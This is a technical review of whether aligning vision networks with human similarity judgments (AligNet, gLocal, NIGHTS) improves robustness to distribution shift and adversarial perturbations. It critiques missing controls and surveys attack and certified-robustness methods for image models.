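Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a ViT-B from random weights on AligNet alone to find out how much the students' performance depended on pretraining. Training took a million steps of 1,024 triplets each, or about 100 passes through the dataset. This network did as well as the pretrained students on Entity-13 and Entity-30 and slightly worse on Living-17 and Nonliving-26. It also came close to them on the THINGS triplets, but it did far worse on the ImageNet variants and in few-shot learning.

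A network can therefore learn almost everything it needs for BREEDS from AligNet's triplets without learning enough to recognise 1,000 classes in difficult photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues likewise conclude that BREEDS and the THINGS triplets are closely related to what networks learn from AligNet, and that pretraining provides other important abilities. A high BREEDS score is a poor predictor of results on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C.

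The "shift" here is also limited, because the test subtypes are new only to the linear probe, as they are with any network pretrained on ImageNet. AligNet's triplets come from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so this is true even when the aligned model is built on DINOv2, CapPa or SigLIP, which didn't learn from ImageNet labels in pretraining.

The students may even have trained on the test images. The *Nature* version lists 167,592 images for Entity-13 and 153,565 for Entity-30, while the whole ImageNet validation set has only 50,000. The numbers fit the training set well, since half of Entity-13's 260 subtypes, at about 1,280 training images each, would come to roughly 166,000. If Muttenthaler and colleagues tested on these images, nearly all the test images would also have appeared in AligNet's triplets, because the average training image appears in about 23 triplets. The triplets don't include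 class labels, but they do indicate which images belong together, which is what BREEDS tests.

A stricter test would remove the test subtypes before creating the triplets. Poodles and German shepherds would then be absent from both the fine-tuning data and the probe's training examples. Poodles would still appear in the web images used to pretrain a network such as SigLIP, but its original and aligned versions share that pretraining, so the comparison would be fair.

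The test also needs to measure the probe's accuracy on new images of the subtypes it was trained on. The AligNet results cover only unfamiliar subtypes, so they can't show whether alignment reduced the drop in accuracy from familiar to unfamiliar subtypes or improved both equally. The gLocal anomaly-detection tests included this comparison, and the gain was larger for unfamiliar subtypes. A similar difference on BREEDS would be much better evidence of robustness than a higher score on unfamiliar subtypes alone.

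How much AligNet appears to help depends heavily on the network and the test. The paper's overview figure illustrates distribution shift with ViT-B, which gained unusually much, on Entity-13 and Entity-30, which belong to the benchmark closest to AligNet's training. Lampinen and Greff write that the aligned models did "much better" at challenges including distribution shift. That describes some BREEDS results fairly, but not the average gain of 1.4 points on ImageNet-R or SigLIP2's results on the ImageNet variants.

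### Replication and neighbouring work

These results come from the group that developed AligNet, so independent tests would add a lot. Mahner and colleagues tested the released models independently, but not on shifted images. The aligned models are public, so repeating the robustness test requires no new human data or fine-tuning. The most useful additions would be ObjectNet, ordinary accuracy for every network, and enough unaligned networks to estimate β. A second set of models, fine-tuned with the same teacher but without its human-trained map, would help separate the effect of the human judgments from the effect of the teacher.

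gLocal and the networks trained on NIGHTS need the same test, with a fully trained classifier on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet. Because gLocal's linear map makes no new linear classifiers available, its comparison should include several penalty strengths for the original network's probe. If one of them gives the same accuracy on shifted images, the map has provided a convenient setting, not new robustness.

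Studies that align networks with brain activity report different benefits. *Monkey upload* describes earlier studies that trained the early layers of networks to match recordings from the primate visual area V1. These studies mainly reported better performance on other tasks and greater robustness to common corruptions and adversarial attacks. Matching V1 probably changes how a network processes the details that noise and blur disturb, whereas AligNet mostly changes later layers. The two approaches might complement each other, but gains from matching brain recordings are not evidence that aligning networks with human similarity judgments improves robustness.

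*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares the errors of people and models on images at different distances from ordinary ones. Vision transformers agreed with people more than convolutional networks did on images moderately far from the ordinary, but less on images much further away. Vision-language models agreed with people most consistently. Agreement about errors is not the same as accuracy, but accuracy could also change with the strength of a shift. An average over all five levels of ImageNet-C could hide a gain under light blur and a loss under heavy blur, so a test of an aligned network should report each level separately.

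## Finding out whether the human data caused the gain

AligNet's student networks are more accurate on most shifted test sets than the networks they started from. Google DeepMind (2025) presents this as evidence that correcting vision models' disagreements with human knowledge makes the models more robust. But the human similarity judgments are only one of several things that change when a network is fine-tuned on AligNet.

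A student may improve because its teacher is a strong network. SigLIP-So400m learned from a huge collection of web images with text, and a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet could pick up some of that knowledge by copying the teacher's similarities, whether or not they match human judgments. A student may also improve because it trains longer on ImageNet images, which would help on tests built from ImageNet classes. The choice of triplets may also help, since it indicates which images belong together, much as class labels do.

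Extra exposure to ImageNet is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that DINOv1 and the supervised ViT-B had already learned from ImageNet, but fine-tuning helped them learn ImageNet classes from one example each. AligNet also kept most of its benefit with a hundredth of the images. The sampling matters, because random triplets produced much worse student models. These experiments don't separate the teacher's own knowledge from what the human answers added to it.

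### The same pipeline without human answers

Muttenthaler and colleagues built a control dataset called UnaligNet. They used the same teacher network, ImageNet images, sampling procedure and training objective as for AligNet, but left out the linear map fitted to the THINGS answers. If UnaligNet students improve as much as AligNet students, the human answers contributed nothing to the gain.

Leaving out the map changes both the clusters and the probabilities for each triplet, because both come from the teacher's representations. The clusters probably matter less, since replacing AligNet's clusters with ImageNet labels made almost no difference.

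The map may also help by rescaling the teacher's dot products, which is unrelated to human knowledge. Training fits the map so that a softmax at temperature 1 gives humanlike probabilities, but the unaligned teacher's dot products may not have a suitable scale. If they were 0.020, 0.005 and 0.004 for the three pairs of fox, starfish and cat, the probabilities would be 0.337, 0.332 and 0.331, and a student would learn almost nothing from them. Muttenthaler and colleagues don't mention tuning a separate temperature for the unaligned teacher, so part of AligNet's advantage could come from better-scaled labels.

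The table splits AligNet's gain in odd-one-out accuracy into two parts, in percentage points. The "teacher" columns show UnaligNet's gain over the original network, and the "human answers" columns show AligNet's further gain over UnaligNet.

| Network | THINGS: teacher | THINGS: human answers | Levels, coarse: teacher | Levels, coarse: human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | +10.7 | +9.5 | +18.7 | +8.3 |
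| ViT-B, supervised | +12.6 | +13.0 | +20.1 | +11.6 |
| ViT-L, supervised | +14.5 | +11.5 | +22.3 | +10.9 |
| DINOv1-B | +1.2 | +12.7 | +3.4 | +9.8 |
| DINOv2-B | −1.8 | +12.6 | −8.0 | +19.2 |
| CapPa-B | +6.4 | +15.1 | +10.6 | +12.5 |
| SigLIP-B | +3.2 | +16.1 | +4.8 | +16.8 |

Copying the unaligned teacher produced about half of the supervised networks' gain on THINGS and about two thirds of their gain on coarse-grained triplets. For the other four networks, most of the gain came from the human answers. DINOv2-B became less humanlike when it copied the unaligned teacher, which makes sense because it had agreed with people more than that teacher did.

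The human answers also changed similarities within a class. Muttenthaler and colleagues selected 200 pairs of pictures, each pair from one ImageNet class, on which the AligNet and UnaligNet versions of ViT-B disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar each pair's content was while ignoring superficial visual features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet version's similarities and at −0.12 (not significantly different from zero) with the UnaligNet version's. Choosing the strongest disagreements exaggerates the typical difference between the versions, but every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet represented as more similar.

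### One-shot accuracy with and without human answers

The one-shot tests measure whether these changes are useful for classification. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran them on ten datasets, including birds, flowers, pets, textures, scenes and types of land use. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 combinations of network and dataset, and the overall improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Some gains were large, such as a 2.7-fold increase in DINOv2's accuracy on pets.

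Most of this benefit remained without human data. AligNet did better than UnaligNet in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, but Muttenthaler and colleagues report that these differences were much smaller than those between AligNet and the original networks. They conclude that the teacher and the distillation method account for a large part of the few-shot improvement.

An analysis of variance gave p < 0.01 for the difference between AligNet and UnaligNet, which means that a difference this consistent would be unlikely if the human answers had no effect on one-shot accuracy. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference, which Muttenthaler and colleagues describe as small without giving an average in percentage points. They also describe only one teacher of each kind, so the test doesn't show how much the result would vary if they fitted the human map again.

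The human answers therefore had a large effect on agreement with people but a small effect on one-shot classification. One likely reason is that several of these datasets require fine distinctions, such as between species of birds or breeds of dogs and cats, while the THINGS answers mostly concern broad categories. The human answers could help more on BREEDS, where broad categories matter more, so the one-shot result is a poor estimate of their effect there.

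### The missing control on shifted images

Neither the preprint, including its supplement, nor the main text of the *Nature* version reports how UnaligNet students perform on BREEDS or the ImageNet variants. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare the aligned students with the original networks, with other training methods and, on BREEDS, with the teacher, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the human answers. The average gain of 5.6 points on ImageNet-A can therefore be attributed only to the whole procedure. The human answers may have caused most or none of that gain, or they may have reduced a larger gain that came from the teacher.

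The teacher is the more likely cause of the gain on ImageNet-A. Networks that learn from images with text can be far more accurate on difficult photographs. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, CLIP scored 45.0% on ObjectNet, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary supervised transformer, and the gap on ImageNet-A was even wider. A student that copies a teacher with similar pretraining would probably improve even without the THINGS answers.

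On Entity-30, one of the BREEDS benchmarks, several students did better than the teacher. Muttenthaler and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that the human part of AligNet plays a larger role than the teacher part. The evidence is weak because a student also has its own pretraining, which it may combine with what the teacher provides. It also learns from triplets that group ImageNet images, and BREEDS tests the grouping of ImageNet subtypes. UnaligNet students have both advantages, so they might beat the teacher as well.

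SigLIP-So400m's own improvement on BREEDS after fine-tuning is somewhat better evidence that the human data helped. The model was both student and teacher, so learning from a stronger network can't explain the gain. But triplet sampling and further training on ImageNet could still explain it.

The representations suggest that some of the BREEDS gain would remain without human data. Muttenthaler and colleagues estimated how UnaligNet changed the distances between images for ViT-B, measured in standard deviations of all the changes. Their estimates imply that two animals of different kinds, such as an owl and a poodle, typically moved closer by about 0.8 standard deviations, roughly as much as with AligNet. Unrelated things, such as an owl and a truck, moved closer by only 0.1, so animals became more distinct from vehicles even with the unaligned teacher.

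UnaligNet had the opposite effect from AligNet on more closely related images. It moved a poodle and a golden retriever apart by about 1.4, while AligNet moved them closer by about 1.5. If these changes affect classification, the human answers should matter less for Entity-13, which has very broad superclasses, than for narrow groups such as dogs. Testing both kinds of student on all four versions of BREEDS would check this.

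Muttenthaler and colleagues also looked at some of the same-class pairs that only AligNet represented as similar, including golf carts, red pandas and tape players. They suspect that UnaligNet represented the pictures in these pairs as less similar because of superficial differences in colour, pixelation or style, such as one picture being in black and white. This gives some reason to expect the human answers to help with renditions and corrupted images. AligNet's average gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C were small, but the unaligned teacher might have produced smaller gains, or losses.

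### Evidence from comparing existing networks

Researchers can also look for a link between alignment and robustness without changing any network. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) present a theory of such a link and test it on a large scale in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*.

In their theory, a teacher, Alice, tells a student, Bob, where a new object belongs among n objects that both already know. She can only answer questions such as whether the new object is closer to a fox than to a starfish. Bob interprets the answers using his own representations. If these match Alice's perfectly, each answer gives him one bit of information. If they differ, an answer is wrong from Bob's point of view with probability ε, and its information content falls to

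C(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of answers Bob needs is proportional to d log(n) / C(ε), where d is the number of dimensions and C(ε) is the information each answer carries when a fraction ε of them are wrong. If 10% are wrong, each answer carries 0.53 bits and Bob needs about 1.9 times as many as with perfect alignment. If 30% are wrong, he needs about 8.4 times as many. At 50% the answers are useless. Above 50% they become useful again, because Bob can reverse them. If 90% are wrong, reversing every answer leaves 10% wrong.

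Researchers can translate class labels into comparisons of this kind, so needing fewer answers corresponds to needing fewer labelled examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predict that networks with very high or very low alignment learn better from few examples than those in between, a U-shaped relation.

They tested this on 491 networks from the PyTorch Image Models library. They measured alignment as agreement with the similarity ratings Peterson and colleagues had collected for six sets of photographs. For the few-shot test, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with between 1 and 80 labelled images per class. The most aligned networks did far better than averagely aligned ones at every number of examples, and the least aligned networks also beat the average ones.

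The U shape in these results matches the theory less closely than it seems to. In the theory, learning is worst when the network and people agree on 50% of comparisons, which is chance. In the test, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how far each network's alignment was from the sample average, which need not be near chance. The theory also gives low alignment an advantage only if a network disagrees with people more often than chance and then reverses its answers. None of the unaligned networks in the AligNet paper scored below chance on THINGS. The least aligned networks may be good at separating classes without arranging them in a humanlike way.

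Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that more aligned networks did better on natural adversarial examples (ImageNet-A) and under domain shift (ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch). To check that this didn't merely reflect better classification, they computed partial correlations, which remove the part of alignment and the part of robustness that a straight line can predict from ordinary ImageNet accuracy, then correlate what remains. The relation persisted, so better ordinary accuracy alone can't explain it.

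Their theory supports the robustness result less directly. They treat a domain shift as a task with no labelled examples, and adversarial examples as images chosen to maximise disagreement between a network and people. They acknowledge that this is less intuitive than the argument about few-shot learning. On ImageNet-A, networks and people also disagree about what a single picture shows, rather than how similar several pictures are.

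### Common causes of alignment and robustness

Correcting for ImageNet accuracy rules out only one alternative explanation. Suppose half of a collection of networks learned from ImageNet and half from a huge set of captioned web images, and all of them classify 80% of ImageNet test images correctly. Suppose also that the web-trained networks are more aligned and more robust, but that alignment is unrelated to robustness within each half. Alignment and robustness will still be strongly correlated across the whole collection, and correcting for accuracy won't change this because every network has the same accuracy.

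Training on varied web images and captions could plausibly produce both robustness and agreement with human similarity judgments. The images include objects in unusual settings and styles, which prepares a network for distribution-shift tests. Captions describe what things have in common, which ImageNet labels leave out. Among the unaligned networks in the AligNet paper, the supervised ViT-B had an average correlation of 0.09 with Peterson and colleagues' ratings of mixed objects, while SigLIP-B reached 0.39. CLIP is less accurate on ordinary images than the supervised transformer, so correcting for ImageNet accuracy would make its robustness stand out even more, but would not show that alignment caused it.

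Sucholutsky and Griffiths state that all their networks were pretrained on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, which would rule out differences in training data. However, the library they used also includes networks trained on much larger datasets before being fine-tuned on ImageNet, so each model's training history needs checking. Even networks trained on identical images differ in objective, data augmentation and regularisation, any of which could affect both alignment and robustness. Many of the 491 networks are variants of the same few designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 491 unrelated networks would.

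Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human alignment is "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for robustness and for learning from limited data. The good few-shot results of the least aligned networks support the claim that alignment isn't necessary. "Sufficient" could mean that highly aligned networks in the collection usually did well, which the study supports, or that making a network highly aligned will improve it, which a comparison of existing networks can't establish.

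The naive linear map made CLIP ViT-L/14 much more aligned with human judgments but much worse at few-shot learning, so greater alignment alone isn't enough to improve it. gLocal improved both, so how a network becomes aligned matters.

### A human signal without similarity judgments

Human data can help a classifier generalise even when it contains no similarity judgments. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) used CIFAR-10H, which records how people's answers were spread over ten classes for each image. If 80% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 20% call it a dog, the network learns from both figures instead of the single label "cat".

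Several convolutional networks were each trained once on single labels and once on the human distributions, then tested on images increasingly unlike the training set. The human distributions improved accuracy on every test set. Cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability, also fell, from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on ImageNet-Far, whose images differ more from the training data.

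On ImageNet-Far, the networks trained on single labels had a cross-entropy above 2.3, which is worse than they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over ten classes. They must have been confidently wrong about many images. The networks trained on human distributions were much less confident when wrong but only slightly less confident when right.

This is fairly direct evidence that people's uncertainty contains useful information, because both versions of each network learned from the same images. But replacing single labels with any distribution can make a network less confident, so comparing these two versions can't show how much people's particular confusions mattered. For AligNet, the result suggests that if human answers do improve robustness, the cause may be the uncertainty in its training probabilities as well as the similarities between objects.

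### Controls for a convincing study

The most useful missing comparison would run the BREEDS and ImageNet tests on the UnaligNet students. Muttenthaler and colleagues have already trained these students for the one-shot tests, so the only extra training needed is for linear probes. A full study would also separate the other explanations by training students in the following ways, with the same number of steps and tuning effort for each.

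| Training | Compare with | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the student's original pretraining method on ImageNet images | Original network | Extra training and exposure to ImageNet |
| Use a frozen copy of the student as the teacher | Continued pretraining | Triplet sampling and the triplet objective |
| Use the unaligned SigLIP teacher | Student's own copy as teacher | The stronger teacher's knowledge |
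| Fit the teacher's map to THINGS answers with the objects shuffled | Unaligned teacher | Fitting any map, including changes of scale |
| Fit the map to similarities from WordNet | Map fitted to shuffled answers | Information about broad categories |
| Fit the map to the real THINGS answers | Map fitted to WordNet | What human judgments add to a category tree |

Shuffling relabels all 1,854 objects consistently, so that every answer about foxes, for example, becomes an answer about telephone booths. The shuffled data have the same amount of disagreement and the same internal structure as the real answers but describe the wrong objects. The gLocal experiment with deliberately wrong answers was a similar control, but it destroyed more of that structure. The WordNet comparison matters for cost as well as theory, because if an existing category tree works equally well, nobody needs to collect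 millions of judgments.

Researchers should choose the temperature separately for each teacher, using held-out ordinary images. They should also repeat the whole procedure, including fitting the map, several times, because repeating only the student's training would miss the variation between teachers. If human data accounted for a fifth of AligNet's ImageNet-A gain, its contribution would be about 1.1 points, which differences between runs could easily hide.

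To show that human answers improve robustness and not just classification, a study has to compare effective robustness:

human effect = [A_shift − β(A_ord)] with human answers − [A_shift − β(A_ord)] without them

The same β applies to both versions. For BREEDS, the researchers would also need to remove the test subtypes from the triplets and use the same subtypes for every version.

As a further check, researchers could fit the teacher's map to 1%, 10% and 100% of the THINGS answers and train a set of students from each teacher. If the answers cause the gain, effective robustness should generally rise with the number of answers until it levels off. If effective robustness stays flat while agreement with people keeps rising, something else in the procedure is making the students more robust.

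## Testing against adversarial perturbations

ImageNet-A contains the same photographs for every model, whereas an attacker computes new perturbations for each one. AligNet's gains on ImageNet-A are therefore not evidence that the aligned networks withstand attack. This is easy to miss because Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe their ImageNet-A results as adversarial robustness, and Muttenthaler and colleagues present ImageNet-A as a test of "model robustness". But adversarial training lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-A, and CLIP, which does unusually well there, has almost no resistance to attack. Attacks in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reduced several CLIP networks' accuracy at judging similarity from over 80% to roughly zero.

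### What a sound test requires

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly computes how the model's loss depends on each pixel value, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and trims the total change if it exceeds the limit ε.

A robustness score means little without ε and the norm used to measure the perturbation. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 lets each pixel value change by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 3, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical network input, changes each value by about 2/255.

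One attack is not enough to show that a network is robust. Some networks have gradients that give the attacker no useful direction even though harmful perturbations exist, a problem called gradient masking. The usual remedy is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD with different losses, one looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and one needs no gradients. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, had to drop seven networks with a simulated V1 layer because altered or masked gradients kept AutoAttack from running. They suspect that earlier studies overestimated the robustness of these networks.

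Even AutoAttack can miss a perturbation that a better attack would find. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. A score near zero therefore shows that a network is not robust, but a high score may only mean that the attack was too weak.

The attacker also needs access to the whole classifier. Croce and colleagues attacked a detector of sexually explicit images that consists of a small classifier on top of CLIP. The detector still caught 28.2% of the explicit images when the attack used only CLIP, but none when the attack also used the small classifier. For an aligned network, the attack should likewise compute gradients through the linear probe and any linear map.

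AligNet models need extra care because their representations tend to grow in scale during fine-tuning. If a probe's score for "fox" exceeds every other score by 200, the softmax gives "fox" a probability that the computer rounds to 1. The gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero, so PGD stalls and the network looks robust. One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions avoids this with a loss that does not depend on scale. As further checks, very large perturbations should reduce accuracy to zero, and extra attack steps should not lower accuracy much.

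### Alignment scores and robustness across 118 models

Hoak and colleagues tested whether more humanlike networks are harder to attack. They took alignment scores from Brain-Score's 106 benchmarks, which include neural and behavioural benchmarks as well as engineering ones that measure performance on tasks such as classifying low-contrast or unusual images. After excluding models that were unavailable or incompatible, they ran AutoAttack on 118 models at ℓ∞ limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. They chose limits well below the usual 4/255 so that the attacks would reveal differences between models instead of reducing every model's accuracy to zero.

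Average alignment predicted robust accuracy poorly. Neural scores were significantly related to robust accuracy at all three sizes but explained at most 13% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.36). Behavioural scores explained 7.1% at the smallest size and had no significant relation at the other two. Engineering scores explained up to 27%, but the relation was not significant at the largest size.

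Individual benchmarks varied widely in how well they predicted robust accuracy. Many behavioural ones correlated negatively with it at the two larger perturbation sizes, and the correlations mostly fell as the attack grew stronger. The best predictors concerned texture and shape. Two of them compare networks' responses to natural-looking textures with those of visual areas V1 and V2. Others use pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and measure how often a network classifies them by shape. A high score on these conflict tests therefore indicates a preference for shape, although the paper's conclusion describes the best predictors as measuring a preference for texture.

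Adversarial training may explain part of the link with shape. Croce and colleagues cite evidence that adversarially robust networks rely more on shape than ordinary ones. If the 118 models included some robust networks, those networks would tend to score well on both the conflict tests and AutoAttack. Some significant results could also arise by chance, because about five of 106 unrelated benchmarks would pass the usual 5% significance test at each attack size.

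Hardly any of this evidence concerns similarity judgments. Ahlert and colleagues found that odd-one-out accuracy is only weakly related to Brain-Score's behavioural measures, so a network aligned on THINGS could behave quite differently from what these correlations suggest. A correlation across existing networks also doesn't show what alignment does to a given network. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) describes earlier work that made networks more robust to attack by training them to match recordings from monkey inferior temporal cortex, but neural recordings are a different training signal from similarity judgments.

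### Attacking networks trained on similarity judgments

DreamSim, the similarity measure trained on the NIGHTS judgments, has almost no resistance to attack. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, perturbed only the reference image in each triplet to try to reverse DreamSim's choice. Its agreement with people fell from 96.2% to 46.3% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and to 0.9% at a limit of 2. Guessing gives 50%, so at the larger limit the attacker controlled nearly every answer. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) likewise reports that imperceptible perturbations often reversed the judgments of such metrics while people's judgments stayed the same.

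DreamSim's failure does not show whether training on human judgments helped or hurt, since the networks inside it may have been just as fragile before that training. The scores that Ghazanfari and colleagues list for DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP probably don't provide a baseline, because the scores without an attack match those of versions already fine-tuned on NIGHTS.

Croce and colleagues compare networks' accuracy on NIGHTS before and after fine-tuning on the human choices. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255. The networks marked "robust" had already undergone adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet.

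| Network | Before: no attack | Before: attacked | After: no attack | After: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 94.5% | 3.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 0.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Robust DINO | 90.9% | 72.2% | 95.0% | 78.2% |
| Robust CLIP ViT-B/32 | 91.1% | 71.8% | 95.3% | 80.8% |
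| Robust CLIP ViT-B/16 | 90.6% | 71.5% | 95.7% | 80.9% |
| Robust CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 90.6% | 74.3% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

After training on human judgments, the ordinary networks scored close to zero under adversarial attack. The test used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, but that is enough for these networks, because a stronger attack could only lower their scores further.

The robust networks gained 6 to 11 points under attack, although they were trained on NIGHTS without perturbed images. One likely reason is that the NIGHTS loss pushes the two distances in a triplet apart, so an attacker has to move the reference image further to reverse their order. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training also makes the networks give less weight to features that are easy to attack. Training on human judgments may therefore make an already robust network somewhat more robust, at least when the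 attacked task is judging similarity.

The same paper includes one test of classification before and after training on NIGHTS. A network labelled each picture as safe, explicit or in between by finding the most similar of 1,500 labelled pictures, and the attacker tried to make explicit pictures look safe with changes of up to 8/255. Training on NIGHTS raised the share of attacked pictures that DINO still labelled explicit from 12.7% to 19.6%. But it also lowered DINO's accuracy on unattacked safe pictures from 79.0% to 72.2%, so the tuned network may simply label more pictures explicit. The attacker didn't know the labelled pictures, and both networks could do worse against an attacker who did.

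No one appears to have published a comparison of adversarial robustness between a network aligned on the THINGS judgments, such as a gLocal or AligNet model, and the original network. The NIGHTS results can't substitute for this comparison because those judgments are perceptual, while the THINGS judgments are mostly conceptual.

The test would be fairly simple to run with the released AligNet models. The original networks will probably score close to zero at 4/255, so the test should include perturbation limits as small as those Hoak and colleagues used. Otherwise, both versions could fail completely and hide a real difference. Testing UnaligNet students too would show whether any gain came from the human answers or from the rest of the procedure.

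### How robust similarity measures work

The methods that do produce robust measures constrain directly how far a perturbation can move a representation. In FARE, one of the two methods of adversarial fine-tuning that Croce and colleagues used, the network φ learns to minimise

max over δ of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

For each training image x, an attack finds the allowed perturbation δ that moves the image's representation furthest from φ_orig(x), the original representation of the unperturbed image. Training then updates the network to reduce this distance. The objectives of gLocal and AligNet include no perturbed images, so they do not train a network to resist attacks in this way.

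LipSim instead builds a limit into the network. If a perturbation has ℓ2 length 0.2, LipSim's representation can move by at most 0.2. This makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change a choice. The guaranteed size is

R = |d_A − d_B| / ‖f(A) − f(B)‖

The bound is the gap between the reference image's distances to options A and B, divided by the distance between the representations of A and B. If the reference's distances are 0.30 and 0.20 and the two representations are 0.5 apart, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 0.2 can reverse the choice. For one version of LipSim, about 66% of choices on NIGHTS are correct and provably can't be reversed by a perturbation of length 36/255, or about 0.14.

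Under attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, the most robust LipSim model that Croce and colleagues tested got 32.8% of NIGHTS choices right. *R-LPIPS* (2023), an adversarially trained version of the older metric LPIPS, got 16.2%. The best robust CLIP network, after fine-tuning on NIGHTS, got 87.2% under attack and 95.0% without an attack, the latter close to DreamSim's score without an attack. However, it offers no formal proof of robustness, and adversarial fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on ordinary classification.

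### Whether robust networks see more like people

Robustness training can also make networks more aligned with human judgments, which could produce a correlation between alignment and robustness. Before any training on NIGHTS, adversarial fine-tuning without similarity judgments raised CLIP ViT-B/32's agreement with people on unattacked triplets from 85.1% to 91.1%. Agreement also rose for every other network in the comparison.

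Agreeing about similarity does not guarantee agreeing about categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images designed to make robust classifiers contradict each other. They chose two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and two classes, such as lion and golden retriever. An image generator, BigGAN, produced candidate pictures, and a search program adjusted the generator's inputs to minimise

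−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(golden retriever)

This sum is small only if the first classifier assigns high probability to lion and the second to golden retriever. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't affect it. Because the generator had learned from photographs, the pictures contained objectlike forms instead of noise. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 such pictures from eight classes. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture by choosing between its two classes.

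Each classifier agreed with people only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures that targeted it. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers matched it only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

The near-chance figures are partly a product of how Reznik and colleagues selected the pictures. The two classifiers being compared always give opposite answers, so each human answer matches exactly one of them. Average agreement across the four classifiers therefore has to be 50%, however humanlike robust networks are in general. A single classifier could still have scored well above 50% if others scored below it. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement. The real result therefore shows that none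 of the four was clearly more humanlike than the others, but it doesn't show how closely robust networks typically match people.

Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make or select the pictures, so nothing forced their average agreement with participants towards 50%. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average (range 60.7% to 73.2%), while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is much better evidence of a general difference between robust networks and people.

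The pictures were still unusually hard for this kind of network, since two robust classifiers had already disagreed on each one. Agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be higher. Reznik and colleagues also tested only robust classifiers, so the results can't show whether adversarial training made categorisation more or less humanlike. The more robust of the 17 classifiers did not show greater agreement, but all of them ranked near the top of a robustness leaderboard, and with so few models only a strong relation would have been detectable.

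Resistance to small perturbations constrains a classifier only near its training images. It doesn't determine where the boundary between lions and golden retrievers falls among pictures unlike any photograph. A network can therefore resist attack and agree with people about pictures similar to its training images, yet categorise strange ones differently.

### The "exponential misalignment" argument

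Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because networks assign far too many images to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the "cat" manifold of a network trained on CIFAR-10 contains every combination of these numbers that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

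To sample this set, they start from random noise and change it step by step until the network's confidence passes 0.9. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One of their two measures is the participation ratio:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the samples in one direction. If the variances in three directions are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18, or 2, because most of the variation lies in fewer than three directions. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard, non-robust CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. This gap is called "exponential misalignment" because volume generally grows exponentially with dimension.

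A set that fills nearly every dimension should lie close to any image. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, the expected squared distance from a random image is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In the CIFAR-10 setting, this distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. A dog picture would then need a much smaller change to enter the "cat" set. But 50 is still far beyond a normal attack. At CIFAR-10's usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a perturbation's squared length is at most about 3. The model therefore shows that more dimensions bring the set closer, but does not explain by itself why such small perturbations succeed.

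The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random images were further from those manifolds. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Salvatore and colleagues report similar trends on ImageNet.

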